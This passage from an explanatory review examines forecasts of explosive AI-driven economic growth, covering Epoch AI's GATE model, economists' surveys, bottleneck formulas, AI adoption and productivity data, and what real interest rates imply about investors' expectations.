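The other route is a burst of automation. If AI takes over most tasks within a few years, output grows very fast as it rises to a higher level, even if growth later slows. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 29 percent a year if it takes nine years, and 8 percent a year if it takes thirty.

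The review weighs nine counterarguments. Governments could restrict AI, although Erdil and Besiroglu think this would take lasting global cooperation despite strong incentives to defect. Land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot quickly increase could run short. Consumers might prefer goods and services from people, automation might spread slowly, and AI might prove hard to control. Erdil and Besiroglu say many of these objections come without numbers, so it is unclear whether they would limit growth to 5 percent or 50. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

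In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagree about what would follow if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gives a 65 percent chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy gives 10 to 20 percent. In Clancy's example, inventing a new technology takes many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines do half of them instantly and the displaced workers move to the other half, invention only doubles in speed. If machines take over 1 percent of tasks a year while ideas become 1 percent harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent. He thinks this describes the twentieth century.

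Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth probably requires either full automation or automation that speeds up. He expects automation to speed up because firms can buy computing power much faster than a population can train engineers. He estimates that the computing power needed to automate 90 percent of tasks would become available no more than a few decades after the computing power needed for the first 20 percent.

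### The GATE model

Epoch AI later built these ideas into a simulation of the world economy. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, connect three parts in a loop:

1. Investment buys effective compute. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases both the amount of computing power and what AI can do with it. Expansion has limits, since a chip factory takes about two years to build and the model writes off 30 percent of its computing hardware every year.
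2. Effective compute automates tasks. AI trained with more of it can do a larger share of human work. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI has already learned.
3. Automation raises output. Digital workers, people and machines together produce more, and part of the increase pays for more computing power.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

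These results come from a model in which every task is essential. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Suppose AI did 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities and all the displaced workers moved to the remaining 70 percent. In the model, total labour input, human and AI, would then be about 2.5 times its level without AI. If capital kept pace, output would rise by the same factor, which equals about five years of growth at 20 percent a year. Growth can stay that high only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

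Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers never move to a new task after AI takes over their old one. With all three changes, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

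The dates in the model are much less believable than the mechanism. With the default settings, growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". The date is early partly because the model assumes a single planner who invests whatever is best for consumers in the long run. In 2025 this planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, nearly a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had pledged to their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho see the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may know something the model leaves out. Epoch AI says in the documentation that the model's results are not its forecasts.

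Some omissions make GATE's projected growth too slow. The model holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI scientists cannot discover better drugs or materials. Other omissions make the projected growth too fast. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, acknowledges that it lets AI do physical work without robots.

### How much computing power a job takes

GATE's least certain step is converting effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, adjusted for better software. When the simulation starts, the largest training run has used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and AI can do 10 percent of tasks. That share starts to rise at roughly 10^30.5 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5 FLOP.

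The upper figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, who estimated what it would take to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. The model's users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Moving this one setting, with the others at their defaults, gives approximately these thresholds:

| AI can do all tasks at | Share of tasks starts to rise at | AI can do 30% of tasks at |
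|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 10^29.0 | 10^29.9 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | 10^30.6 | 10^31.9 |
| 10^41 FLOP | 10^32.6 | 10^34.5 |

The computing power needed to push growth above 20 percent could differ by a factor of about 40,000 from one case to another. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues assume that computing power increases a hundred-thousandfold per decade, which makes that a difference of about nine years. They say they have only weak evidence for the point where the share starts to rise. They also cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Much of the later progress would then have to come from better software or from running models longer on each problem.

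Epoch AI published two outside reviews of the model. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks its projections are too slow. He argues that its assumptions in effect leave out AI that works faster or better than people, including AI that speeds up AI research. When he ran the scenario meant to be faster than 95 percent of possibilities, it was still slower than the outcome he considers most typical. The other reviewer praises the model's treatment of hardware and software but objects to its use of one fixed number for how much people and AI depend on each other. AI that assists experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later. The reviewer warns that many of the model's broad conclusions could change if that number varied over time or between industries.

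Neither reviewer offers better evidence on how much computing power each task needs. The single scale is also doubtful, because tasks that look equally hard to people can differ enormously for AI. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project and built its first version, made this point in a 2025 conversation with Matthew Barnett, who also worked on it. They noted that AI had gone from very weak to excellent at mathematics within five years, but had improved far less at carrying out long plans and recovering from mistakes. Erdil thought those everyday abilities mattered more for the economy, and saw no clear trend in them to extrapolate.

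Erdil's own forecast was therefore far slower than the model's default. His median estimate was that growth above 5 percent, sustained for a couple of years, was more than 30 years away, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years. Even if AI matched people at everything, Barnett was only 70 to 80 percent sure that growth would exceed 30 percent. Erdil still expects explosive growth eventually. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Besiroglu have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they also have a financial interest in the idea.

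Erdil says that before he studied AI, he might have guessed from the outside view alone that 30 percent growth was 200 years away. He shortened his estimates because of what he learned about AI, and AI companies' revenue influenced him most. In 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By 2025 OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year, and he found the company's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible.

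### Other double-digit forecasts and the trend in 2026

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent also comes from a model, one that shares GATE's central assumption that more computing power lets AI do increasingly complex tasks. Korinek and Suh compare scenarios that differ in how complex human work can get. If that complexity has a limit, AI eventually reaches it and does all the work, as in the 20-year scenario that gives 18 percent. People still have a role in the economy if there are always enough harder tasks left. The 18 percent follows from assuming full automation by a given date, so it isn't evidence that the date is right.

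Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. This is his judgment and is not based on a published growth model. The figure is well above the most extreme scenario Anthropic published in 2026, which averages about 7 percent a year to 2030.

The best-known measure of the capability trend, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached just under an hour for the best model. The exponential trend still held in early 2026. At that pace, three more doublings from March 2025 would bring the task length to nearly eight hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

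Progress on software has therefore been at least as fast as the trend implied, which weakens Erdil's 2025 argument that AI was improving only slowly at long tasks. But a forecaster who wants a growth rate still has to convert hours of programming into a share of all the work in the economy, including nursing, building and driving. METR's tests don't cover those jobs, and GATE makes the conversion using an estimate based on the brain and evolution.

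## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Similar views of AI, different views of the economy

Most economists who forecast modest growth expect AI to keep improving. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 69 economists put the chance that AI would reach the moderate or rapid scenario by 2030 at 61 percent on average. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most work. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, so respondents could not assume that AI would be too expensive to use.

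| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030, overall forecast | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 52 AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 38 top forecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 401 members of the public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are medians, and none comes close to 30 percent. This is partly because, even with rapid progress, the median economist expected AI to assist with only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024.

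Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. They use this as evidence against Cunningham's view that the dispute is mainly about AI capabilities.

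The result is weaker evidence about people outside the sample. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people who both assume it may imagine very different AI systems. The survey form also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. Cunningham was describing people who publish forecasts of 3 to 30 points, and they may well expect more from AI than the rapid scenario describes.

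Debate has done little to bring the two sides together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accuracy, how likely it was that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. Participants read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. It also describes a follow-up in which 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

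Asterisk attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. Growth models produce explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people rely on beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI. The tournament figures show how much evidence it would take to overcome those beliefs. To move from a probability of 2.5 percent (odds of 1 to 39) to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), a superforecaster would need evidence thirteen times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, and a single good year for productivity is much weaker evidence than that.

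### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

One substantive disagreement concerns bottlenecks, the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much the economy would gain if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who criticised Davidson's report.) The size of GDP afterwards, as a multiple of its size before, is

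gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP. Suppose half of that pays for cognitive work and AI takes over all of it, so that s is one-third and 1/(1 − s) is 1.5. With σ at 0.3, the exponent is 0.43 and GDP rises by 19 percent. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and GDP rises by 50 percent.

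| Share of GDP that AI makes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If AI took ten years to take over cognitive work, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth with σ at 0.3 and 4.1 points with σ at 0.5, but only during those ten years.

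In the formula, displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and the gains would rise from 19 and 50 percent to 78 and 125 percent. The GATE model includes this movement, which helps explain why it projects faster growth.

Nobody has a reliable value of σ for AI. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, while Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5 in Anthropic's scenarios. The 0.5 figure traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates are above 1, values at which bottlenecks no longer limit output.

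Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread. In their full model, automation speeds up invention, and new inventions make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers:

- In the first, AI continues the history of American private business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant.
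- In the second, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the actual rate, so the economy has not followed that path. The first simulation depends on an estimate of how many tasks businesses have automated since 1950. Jones and Tonetti got this estimate by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

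Coey (2026) replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks by a fixed rule, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was limiting production. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Its figures come from decades of data that mostly predate the recent advances in AI. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

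The point about research is hard to dismiss, because a task that held back the whole economy would command a very high price. But research can remove a bottleneck only if a machine could do the task at all. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be needed for several decades to run a kindergarten classroom or help a confused dementia patient through the night. They agree with the optimists that growth could explode once machines can do every such task, so this part of the dispute is about whether and when that will happen.

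Charles Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, in which American growth in 2030 is 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it saves and how much it automates outright. All three use the same value of σ, so bottlenecks don't explain any of the difference in growth. The highest figure is the growth rate in the final year of a very fast transition, and Korinek and colleagues do not extend the scenarios beyond 2030.

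Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists who commented on a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one economist said the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by less than 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

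### How fast AI is spreading

Generative AI has reached users faster than earlier technologies. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, cites a survey in which 55 percent of Americans reported using AI by August 2025, and a Stanford figure that 78 percent of businesses used it in 2024. He notes that businesses adopted personal computers and the internet more slowly at comparable stages. Electricity spread even more slowly. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the historian Paul David calling the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

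Someone with a computer can start using a chatbot in minutes, but the number of people who have tried AI is a poor guide to how much they gain from it. Electricity's large gains, for example, came only after owners had rearranged their factories.

Measures of regular use are much lower. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and in late 2025 only 18 percent had. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives also reported larger productivity gains than their firms' measured results showed.

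Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it about a tenth of the time they did those tasks, or in 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030 that share reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Firms that already have AI could account for much of that increase by using it more, which is quicker than adopting it from scratch.

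Shallow use also explains why large time savings in trials have had little effect on the whole economy. If AI assists with 3 percent of work hours and saves a quarter of that time, output per hour rises by less than 1 percent.

### What the productivity figures show

The latest official figures put American labour productivity growth at 2.1 percent a year, which is respectable but still below the 1947–2007 average of 2.3 percent.

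In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

Comparisons between industries support the same conclusion. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) groups industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but each group's trend has stayed fairly steady. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but a few industries account for most of the gains, and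 AI adoption explains little of the overall shift.

Alex Imas, who with Moll has bet against growth of 15 percent, is more impressed by the national figures. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he writes that a large upward revision to the data shows signs of gains from AI. The industry comparisons are better evidence, because many things besides AI can raise national productivity.

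The same problem affects the bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson. Brynjolfsson wins if US nonfarm productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. He appears to be ahead. Karger and colleagues put labour productivity growth at 1.94 percent in their 2025 baseline, and the latest yearly figure is higher. If growth has averaged 2 percent since the bet began, Gordon needs it to average less than about 1.4 percent for the rest of the period to win.

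A win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI caused the productivity growth. The bet's period includes 2020, when lockdowns cut many low-paid service jobs, which raised average output per hour. It also includes the pickup that Federal Reserve staff attribute to other causes. A win would also be little evidence for explosive growth, since the bet's threshold of 1.8 percent is below the average for the decades after 1947.

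These data can't rule out a later acceleration, because most forecasts of rapid growth put it in the future. Anthropic's three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation that continues past trends, growth looks the same with and without full automation for about 75 years. If the productivity J-curve applies, the figures could understate AI's value while firms reorganise.

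Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using AI, although imports of computer equipment offset much of the effect. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. Anton Korinek, quoted by Axios, expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading, and how much it raises productivity.

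The figures are evidence against forecasts of an early explosion in growth. GATE's default setting projects that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, and nothing in the American data for 2026 suggests that growth is nearing that rate.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer evidence about the future that productivity figures cannot. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now. Companies would also want to borrow to build the machines driving the growth. More borrowing and less saving would push rates up.

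A standard formula for the size of the effect is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, g is expected growth in their spending, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

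In late 2025 the US government could borrow for ten years at just under 2 percent above inflation, and for thirty years at about 2.5 percent above. These rates were below zero in 2021, but their late 2025 levels were typical of the early 2000s. Large government deficits can also push rates up, so even the rise since 2021 is weak evidence about AI.

One objection is that the gains may not go to the people who save. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, because the gains go to the owners of capital. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers who expected this would have good reason to save more, which would hold interest rates down. The return on capital in the scenario rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, but Korinek and colleagues note that their model omits the link between growth and returns, and that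 adding it could raise the figure substantially.

Investors may also be wrong. Someone who expects interest rates to rise sharply can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may take years to pay off, and few investors have enough money to move such a large market alone.

A small chance of explosive growth also raises interest rates only slightly. Suppose investors think growth over the next ten years will be either 2 percent or 30 percent a year. With θ at 1, a 10 percent chance of the higher rate adds only about one percentage point to the ten-year interest rate, because an extra dollar is worth little in a future where everyone is rich. A 50 percent chance adds about six points. Real rates near 2 percent make it unlikely that investors put the chance of explosive growth within ten years at 50 percent, but they could still put it at a few percent.
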